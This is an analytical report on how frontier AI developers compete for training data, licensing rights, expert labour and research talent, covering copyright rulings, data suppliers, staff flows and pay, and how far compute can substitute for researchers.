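| Reddit | Google | Early 2024 | $60M a year | No |
| Reddit | OpenAI | May 2024 | — | No |
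| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | — | No |
| Associated Press | Google | January 2025 | — | No |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | — | No |
| Shutterstock | Apple | 2024 | $50M | No |
| Shutterstock | Amazon | 2024 | $25–50M | No |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI | August 2024 | — | No |
| Condé Nast | Meta | November 2026 | — | No |
| Folha (Brazil) | Google, OpenAI | 2026 | — | No |
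| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25M a year | Not known |

Six of these seven licensors sell to more than one developer. The sample favors large publishers, which are most able to find several buyers, so the share may be lower among small ones. The Reddit and Shutterstock prices are from *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*. The News Corp price for OpenAI is from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), which warns that few of the deals it lists have been confirmed by both parties. The newest entry is Condé Nast's agreement with Meta, which *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported on November 30.

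Exclusive licenses are rare because a developer that wants one has to make up for what its competitors would have paid. If five developers would each pay a publisher $50 million a year, an exclusive license would cost $250 million a year. Keeping the text from competitors is rarely worth the extra $200 million, because other publishers cover the same events. An earlier sale also doesn't seem to reduce the price much. OpenAI's deal with News Corp averages about $50 million a year, and Meta later agreed to pay News Corp up to the same amount.

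The New York Times is the closest example of an archive that one developer has and another lacks. The newspaper licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, according to CJR, a journalism review. But the obstacle for OpenAI is its dispute with the newspaper, and Amazon isn't known to have asked for exclusive rights.

Price is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from licensing an archive. Google pays SpaceX more than 15 times as much each month to rent GPUs as the $60 million it pays each year for its Reddit license. A small start-up may be unable to afford $60 million, so licenses probably widen the gap between large and small developers more than the gaps among large ones.

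Developers also choose different publishers. Someone interviewed by the Reuters Institute said that OpenAI seemed to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signed a handful more and Amazon and Microsoft were trying marketplaces. OpenAI has since signed India's two largest newspaper groups, for about $5 million and $3 million a year, so the pattern isn't strict. A new kind of license could increase the overlap if more developers buy it, because they would all have the same archives. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes this license, which covers many publishers and pays each one according to how its work is used.

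Many licenses no longer cover training. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026, told The Media Copilot that training rights were becoming less common in them (*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Publishers now often sell the right to fetch and show current articles when a user asks a question. Digiday describes Axios's deal with OpenAI this way and says it includes attribution and links to the Axios site. Anthropic's first agreement with a news publisher was with the Associated Press. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects that agreement to election night, when a chatbot needs results that can't be in its training data. Lacking such a license makes a developer's product less useful but doesn't make its next model worse.

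### What the courts have changed

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training counts as "fair use", which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors. The two that have mattered most in AI cases are whether the copying serves a new purpose (lawyers call this "transformative" use) and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 a California judge ruled in a lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. He found that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). The settlement is large for a copyright case, but it is only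 about 2% of what Anthropic owes for compute over the next year.

Two days after the Anthropic decision, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but his reasoning was more favorable to publishers. He thought training without permission would usually not be fair use, because a model could flood the market with competing books. Meta won because the authors suing it hadn't produced evidence of this. Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

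The first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors add to court opinions. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

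The ruling is much narrower than some headlines, which said it ended fair use wherever a licensing market exists. Ross's product only returned passages from existing court opinions and couldn't write anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI. The ruling also doesn't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing most of the cases against frontier developers. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), judges were beginning to agree in February that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

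The courts disagree more about lost license fees. Thomson Reuters could argue that Ross had damaged a market for training data, and Mills quotes the appeals court as saying that such a market is "rapidly developing". The two California judges rejected this kind of argument as circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if the developer needed a license, which is the question the court is trying to answer. If other courts follow the appeals court, developers' own deals could count against them, since every license they buy is evidence that a market exists.

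The largest case is still undecided. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that news publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The US government supports OpenAI on this question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which backs neither side, told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

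| How a developer gets or uses text | Position in the US in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buys books and trains a general-purpose model on them | Fair use in one district court, doubted by another |
| Keeps a library of pirated books | Not fair use, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle |
| Copies a company's material to train a direct competitor to its product | Not fair use in the one appeals court to rule |
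| Bypasses a site's technical protections | Undecided, with lawsuits in progress |
| Shows publishers' text in a chatbot's answers | Undecided, though many developers now pay for it |

Courts in other countries may rule differently. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists a German ruling that AI models contained song lyrics in reproducible form, and another that a nonprofit's dataset fell within an exception for data mining.

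A broad ruling against fair use would restrict every developer, but not equally. Google and Meta could rely more on the large amounts of text and video from their own services. Developers that have already trained on disputed text might have to pay damages, while new ones would have to buy licenses before they had any revenue. Copyright law could therefore give one developer an advantage over another without making text scarcer.

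### Experts and practice environments

Developers increasingly pay people to create new data. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes the work of a writer hired by Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for such work. She joined several hundred people who made up questions a chatbot user might ask, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her which developer the data was for.

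The lists of criteria matter because many kinds of work have no automatic test. A model can learn to program by trial and error because a computer can check whether its code runs, but a computer can't check whether a financial analysis is good unless an expert has written down the criteria for a good one.

Suppliers also build practice environments, simulated workplaces where a model can try a task repeatedly. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, invoices to process, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. Mercor agreed in July to buy Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments.

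An expert who is writing training data for one developer can't work for another at the same time. Once the data exists, both developers could train on it at almost no extra cost, unless the first developer's contract forbids it. A supplier can charge more for data that nobody else has, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) relays reports of buyers paying for exclusive rights. Data made to order may therefore be exclusive more often than news archives are.

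The supply of experts doesn't look tight overall. Mercor had $614 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At $45 an hour, the starting rate advertised for the writing job, the contractors' share would cover about 9 million hours, or 12 hours a week for each of the roughly 30,000 professionals who work through Mercor in a typical week. The average rate is probably higher, which would mean fewer hours. Most of these people seem to work part time, and the United States alone has over a million lawyers, so higher pay could bring in many more. The exception is narrow specialties, where there may be only a few hundred people who can write the questions.

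Good data is harder to find than data in general. Huxiu reports that developers have begun to test whether purchased data improves their models and to blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive. The deal valued Scale at over $29 billion. Scale had been working for several of Meta's competitors, and its staff could see what data those companies ordered. A large order for chemistry questions, for example, would show that a developer was trying to make its models better at chemistry.

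Within days of the deal, Google was planning to cut ties with Scale, according to Reuters. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, equal to almost a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. OpenAI also confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had started to do so before the deal because it needed more specialized data. The investment therefore seems to explain Google's decision better than OpenAI's.

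Meta's gain doesn't appear to have left its competitors short of data. They had other suppliers, which grew quickly. Meta itself was buying from one of these, Mercor, until it suspended the work after a security breach in March 2026, and it hadn't resumed by July. Huxiu puts the leak at four terabytes. A breach at a shared supplier can expose all the developers that use it, which gives each some reason to bring the work in-house or divide it among several suppliers.

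Nobody has published 2026 market shares for data suppliers, so the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index can't be calculated. Mercor is one of the largest suppliers, with annualized revenue of about $2 billion in June, and it competes with Scale, Surge AI and Handshake AI, among others. *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported in July that Mercor was seeking $500 million from investors at a $20 billion valuation. New suppliers have also grown at a pace that would be hard to imagine in chip manufacturing. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (硅谷101, 2026).

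Buyers of training data look more concentrated than sellers. AI model companies provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, compared with 68% at TSMC. Its heavy reliance on labor would lower its margin anyway, but the figure is not evidence that data suppliers can charge developers whatever they like.

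Chinese developers use some of the same suppliers. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers. Export controls have split the supply of chips much more than the supply of expert data.

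### Data from a developer's own users

A developer can see how people use its own products but not how they use its competitors'. It learns which answers they reject, how they reword questions and whether they keep the code a model wrote. Selling these records would help competitors and anger users, and privacy law may forbid it, so user data is the least shared of the four kinds of data.

Many people think that user data gives the leader an advantage that feeds on itself, because more users provide more data, which improves the model, which attracts more users. Whether the advantage really grows by itself depends on two numbers. Let a be the percentage by which quality improves when user data grows by 1%, and b the percentage by which the number of users grows when quality improves by 1%. If an outside event brings in 1% more users, and data grows in step with users, the final increase is

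total increase = 1% / (1 − a·b)

as long as a·b is below 1. If a is 0.05 and b is 4, then a·b is 0.2 and the final increase is 1.25%. The loop makes the original gain a quarter larger and then stops. For the lead to keep growing without further help, a·b would have to be at least 1. With a at 0.05, a 1% improvement in quality would have to bring in 20% more users.

Those values are made up, and nobody outside the developers has good estimates of the real ones. Some evidence suggests that a isn't zero. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how someone used an AI product, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. One founder asked a friend at DeepSeek about technology trends, and the friend said to stop making products and sell data instead. These sales also show that a developer with few users can buy some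 of the data it lacks from companies that make AI applications.

Having more users, and so more data from them, has not reliably kept AI developers ahead of their rivals. Google and Meta had billions of users long before ChatGPT existed, but OpenAI still overtook them in chatbots. OpenAI has had far more users than Anthropic, yet Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly. The total number of users may be the wrong measure, though, because a record of a programmer fixing a bug, with a test that shows whether the fix worked, may improve a model more than thousands of casual chats. Claude Code could give Anthropic an advantage in such records, but AI developers commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, so many of the best records may be unavailable.

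### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write training data. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem 100 times, and the developer keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of the six solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error alone solved 47.0%.

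Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models get worse when each generation learns only from the output of the one before, because rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can avoid this decline by adding model output to the original human data instead of replacing it. Since developers can keep their human data, the second experiment is closer to what they would do in practice.

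Synthetic data reduces the need for human text but uses more compute. A developer that generates 100 attempts for every one it keeps, for example, uses inference capacity that could have served customers. A developer short of chips is therefore also less able to make up for a shortage of data.

Synthetic data doesn't remove the need for experts, at least in fields such as law and medicine where no computer can mark the answer. An expert can write the criteria once and a model can produce thousands of attempts to be marked against them, so each hour of the expert's time yields more data. Buyers then have the new problem of telling synthetic data from data written by experts. Huxiu relays reports of suppliers selling synthetic data with an expert's endorsement.

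Training on a competitor's outputs is cheaper still, because the competitor has already paid for the data and training that produced them. Developers' terms of service usually forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but a developer can't easily tell an ordinary customer from one collecting training data.

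## Research talent

Developers compete for researchers' time as they do for hours on a GPU, because a researcher who joins Anthropic can no longer work for Google DeepMind. But a researcher's knowledge can spread to a new employer without the old one losing it. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Google DeepMind no longer has his time, but his former colleagues still know how to build AlphaFold.

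In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used chip patents to follow engineers between companies and found that in Silicon Valley ideas moved with them. Hiring probably matters more as a way to learn competitors' ideas in AI now that developers publish less. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some sensitive generative AI papers for six months. A competitor that wants the results sooner can try to hire one of the researchers.

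Under trade secret law, a developer that hires a researcher can use the researcher's general skill but not a former employer's confidential code or documents. This distinction is hard to enforce, because someone who has watched an approach fail at one developer will avoid it at the next without copying any files. That could save the new employer weeks of compute.

### A small pool inside a large one

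Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend on how much experience someone needs to be counted. Zeki Data (2025), a British company that tracks technical workers, based its annual report on the top 800,000 people in AI. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Zeki used public information to count 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. That count excludes managers and executives, so it omits some people who lead training runs.

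Nobody publishes a count of those leaders, but early headcounts allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and Anthropic had 85 at the start of that year, according to The Information. Together they had about 460 people, including lawyers and recruiters, shortly before GPT-4 and the first Claude came out. If one in four had led a substantial part of a training run, such as choosing the data or keeping thousands of chips working together, that would be about 115 people. Google and Meta had groups of their own, and more people have gained this experience with each later model. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a few hundred people, about 1% or 2% of the size of Zeki's group.

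The shortage seems to be limited to a small pool of AI specialists. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that follows the careers of more than 650 million people, found that 12 large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. A general shortage of engineers would not leave so many graduates without offers. But companies do want more AI specialists. The share of engineers who work on AI and machine learning has grown by 39% since ChatGPT came out.

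Universities and retraining can enlarge the wider pool of researchers, but the small pool of people with experience working on tens of thousands of chips grows mainly inside the frontier developers, because few other places let anyone practice at that scale. Higher pay can persuade an experienced person to change employers or put off retirement, but it can't produce many more such people within a year. AI agents that do research work may eventually ease the shortage.

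### Who gains from whom

The best-known figures on movement between developers come from SignalFire (2025). According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lost 11% to 12% of these employees a year, and OpenAI and Meta lost 18% to 20%. About 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year, according to SignalFire's 2026 report. The 2025 and 2026 figures cover different kinds of staff, but they suggest that only OpenAI and Meta were losing people unusually fast.

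SignalFire also compared moves between pairs of developers, and Fortune (2025) reported that both main ratios favored Anthropic. The 2026 report doesn't update them, and it leaves out Meta's AI group because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of Meta. The latest detailed figures are Zeki's, which track people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026.

| From | To | Period | Flow |
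|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | Before May 2025 | 8 engineers for each one who went the other way |
| Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Before May 2025 | Almost 11 engineers for each one who went the other way |
| Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Year to August 2026 | 25% of leavers |
| Google DeepMind | Meta | Year to August 2026 | 21% of leavers |
| Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Year to August 2026 | 14% of leavers |
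| Google DeepMind | Everywhere else | Year to August 2026 | 40% of leavers |

Some researchers have started their own companies. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which investors have valued at $5.1 billion. In August Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Such companies compete with the frontier developers for staff.

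When Anthropic hires someone from Google DeepMind, the displacement ratio is 1 at first. But Google DeepMind can fill the vacancy with someone from Meta, and Meta can then replace that person with someone from a university. For an ordinary engineer, the final loss to any one developer may therefore be small. For someone who has led a frontier training run, the ratio may stay close to 1, because almost everyone with similar experience already works for a competitor.

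Zeki also reports how many people each developer hired for each one who left. These ratios are easy to misread because they depend on growth as well as departures. If a developer loses a fraction d of its staff in a year and its headcount grows by a fraction g, then

arrivals / departures = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

Suppose two developers each lose 10% of their staff a year. If the first doubles in size and the second grows by 10%, the first hires 11 people for each person who leaves, and the second hires two. Employees are equally likely to leave either developer, but the ratio of hires to departures makes the first look far better at keeping people.

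The last column of this table gives the ratio each developer would have if it lost 10% of its staff a year and grew at the rate Zeki measured.

| Developer | Growth in research staff per year | Actual arrivals per departure | Arrivals per departure if 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 | 4 |
| Meta | — | 3 | — |

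Anthropic seems better at keeping researchers than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even after accounting for growth, which alone would put its ratio well ahead. Its ratio is higher than growth predicts, while theirs are about half what growth predicts. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover only 2025 or, for Google DeepMind, the third quarter of 2026.

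The available ratios also conflict. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times as fast as they were losing people. At that ratio, if Anthropic was growing at Zeki's rate, it would be losing at least half its engineers every year, which is very hard to reconcile with its 80% retention over two years. Zeki's ratio of 22 implies that about 7% leave each year, which is much more plausible.

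Differences in size also distort the ratios between pairs of developers. If Google DeepMind had ten times as many engineers as Anthropic and the same fraction moved each way, ten would join Anthropic for each one who left it for Google DeepMind. SignalFire acknowledged that Google DeepMind's larger team explained part of the 11-to-1 ratio. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300, so adjusting for size would reduce their 8-to-1 ratio to about 3 to 1, still in Anthropic's favor.

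According to Zeki, Google DeepMind made 49% of the research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Its share fell by more than 60%, but if hiring there grew by 23% a year, as it did across the sector, the number of people Google DeepMind hired fell by only about 30%.

About two people joined Google DeepMind for each one who left. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 15.6% of joiners and 19.2% of leavers, so the company would have gained roughly 31 of them for every 19 it lost. Zeki also describes this as a net loss, because the percentage was higher among leavers. These figures don't measure whether the newcomers are as good as Noam Shazeer, a leader of the company's Gemini project, who left for OpenAI in June.

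### What developers pay

Very high pay for a few people suggests that they are scarce. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers on that scale. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, agreed to a package worth about $250 million over four years.

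Such an offer can make commercial sense. Deitke's package comes to $62.5 million a year, and Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025. A developer spending that much on compute would recover the cost of the package if the researcher made that compute 1.5% more productive.

Anthropic's stock market listing produced even larger numbers, but they are a worse guide to how scarce talent is. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion other stock awards. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the value of employees' holdings at about $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Much of this value came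 from the rise in the share price after Anthropic granted the awards, so the company didn't have to offer anyone $44 million to join in 2023.

Most employees also have much less than the average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. If all 2,800 still work at Anthropic, the typical employee probably has a little over $10 million.

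The accounting cost of stock awards gives a better idea of what Anthropic pays to hire and keep people. The research firm Sacra reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter of 2026, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The official result was a loss of $567 million. The adjusted figure leaves out stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which explain most or all of the $3.1 billion difference. Subtracting the $2 billion charge for the employee donation program leaves at most about $1.1 billion for stock pay, or roughly $200,000 per employee for the quarter. The full cost may be higher, because private companies often delay recording some awards until they go public.

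Anthropic's listing could make its employees more likely to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. Palazzolo raised this question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but the effect will be easier to judge in 2027, when employees have been able to sell more.

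Anthropic's listing may also make it harder for the company to hire. Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left for OpenAI and Anthropic partly to get stock in companies that had not yet listed. New recruits can no longer get Anthropic options at $2.91, while OpenAI can still offer them the chance of a large gain when it lists.

### Staff against compute

Developers spend much more on compute than on people. Epoch AI divided the spending of three of them into categories.

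| Developer and period | Total spending | Compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 70% | 30%, including other costs | — |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 62% | 23% | 15% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections, which may have left out stock pay.

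In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion, about nine times its estimated stock pay. Including salaries would narrow the gap. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $6.6 million per employee, slightly less than Nvidia's. Giving every employee another $500,000 a year would cost about $2.7 billion, or 7% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at the third-quarter rate. The largest developers can therefore keep raising pay for the same few hundred people, while universities and most start-ups can't.

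### What slows movement

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set time. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other within days. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. In 2009, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there changed jobs about 8% less often after the change than they otherwise would have.

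British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and employers can also require long notice periods. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind employees in Britain had non-competes lasting six months or a year, and that the company paid them during that time. Researchers in this position don't work for any developer and their knowledge goes out of date, so non-competes slow the spread of ideas as well as the movement of people.

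Unvested stock discourages employees from leaving, wherever they live. Companies usually hand over stock awards in stages, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. At the listing price, an Anthropic employee with 100,000 unvested options exercisable at $2.91 would have given up about $8 million by leaving. A competitor can offer to replace that money, but the cost of doing so rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

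Visas slow some job changes. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, can move only after the new employer files a petition, and may have to restart part of an application for permanent residence. Large developers have lawyers to handle this, but an immigrant who wants to leave and start a company usually has a harder time.

A developer can also hire a whole team at once. Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection AI that year. In these deals the buyer typically licenses the start-up's technology and hires its staff without buying the company, which may avoid a long merger review. The new staff already know how to work together. But they can still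 leave, as Shazeer did when he went to OpenAI less than two years after returning to Google.

Loyalty to a mission is harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said people were staying anyway. But those people also owned stock that was rising quickly in value. At Google DeepMind, a change in mission may have driven some people away. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

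### Does compute attract researchers?

If researchers go where the chips are, a developer that gains compute will also find it easier to hire, which makes compute and talent harder to treat as separate inputs. The clearest examples come from universities. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 relays a July 2026 report that professors from Stanford and the University of Illinois had joined Meta and a University of Virginia researcher had joined Anthropic. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

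Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Over that period, companies came to have much more compute than universities. They also paid much better, so the trend doesn't show how much of the shift was due to compute.

Compute explains moves between frontier developers less well. Google DeepMind probably had more compute for research than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but more researchers were leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic than for any other company. Compute per researcher would be a better measure, because a large lab may have little for each team, but nobody seems to have published it. A convincing study would check whether a developer's hiring improves after a large new data center opens, while allowing for changes in pay and share price.

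For now, it seems likely that compute draws researchers out of universities, which have far less of it than AI developers, but has less effect on their choice between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These departures could worsen the shortage of researchers in the long run, because professors train the next generation and Gonzalez expects most colleagues who join AI developers on leave not to come back.

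### How much a few people matter

Anthropic is the best evidence that a small group can be decisive. Seven people founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. By May 2026 it had passed OpenAI in market value and reported revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's staff also showed their collective power in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board brought him back within days.

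Other cases suggest that teams replace people quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the year after former employees founded Anthropic. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief research officer and a vice president of research announced their departures on the same day. Three months later OpenAI presented o3, which was much stronger than the company's earlier reasoning models. All eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had left Google by 2023, but Google still built Gemini.

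These recoveries are less conclusive than they look. When a model comes out within months of a departure, the people who left have usually done much of the work on it. No one can know how far ahead Google would have been if the researchers who developed the Transformer had stayed, and Google evidently placed a high value on getting one of them back.

Counting departures also doesn't fully explain why a team broke up. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left Google DeepMind. But the company had itself moved most of the original authors to other projects, including Gemini, so the breakup of the team was partly its own decision.

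Studies of other sciences can compare research output after scientists were lost with what it would have been otherwise. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found in 2010 that when a leading life scientist died unexpectedly, their collaborators produced 5% to 8% less research, adjusted for quality, and didn't recover. Fabian Waldinger studied German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals or buildings to wartime bombing. In the short run, losing 10% of the scientists reduced output about four times as much as losing 10% of the buildings, and the damage lasted longer. AI research depends on expensive equipment much more than most science did in the 1930s, so the difference between losing people and losing equipment is probably smaller for AI.

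Losing one researcher is likely to be a lasting but modest setback for a large developer. A group that leaves together can do more damage, because it already has the skills and trust it needs to start a competitor. The departures that led to Anthropic's founding probably hurt OpenAI more by creating another company that bids for the same chips and researchers than by slowing OpenAI's research.

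## How far one input can replace another

A developer that is short of one input can sometimes use more of another. Developers already switch between kinds of chip, build gas plants where the grid is full, and have models write training data. In 2026 the most important substitution is using AI compute in place of researchers' work, because AI agents can now do part of a researcher's job. Better algorithms can also let developers do the same work on fewer chips.

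### What twice as many researchers would add

Economists describe such exchanges with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common choice for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily compute and labor replace each other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At 0 the scarcer input alone determines research effort. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).)

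Suppose compute and labor have equal weights and the developer starts with one unit of each, so research effort is also 1. The table shows research effort when labor increases and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

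Doubling labor raises research effort by 47% at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 33% at 0.5. The elasticity matters much more for larger increases. At 0.5, no number of researchers could more than double research effort. Hiring rarely more than doubles or triples a developer's staff in a year, but AI agents could multiply research labor by ten or more.

Equal weights probably overstate labor's contribution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer minimizes its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of research spending. If labor is a quarter of spending, doubling labor raises research effort by 22% at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 and by 14% at 0.5.

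### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, published what seem to be the only estimates of this elasticity for frontier developers. They inferred it from what developers bought. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing developer uses more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

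ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is pay per employee and r is the price of a unit of compute. If pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a developer with an elasticity of 2.58 would use about six times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 41% more.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

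In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute, because the experiments that help researchers improve frontier models may have to grow as the models do. They divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

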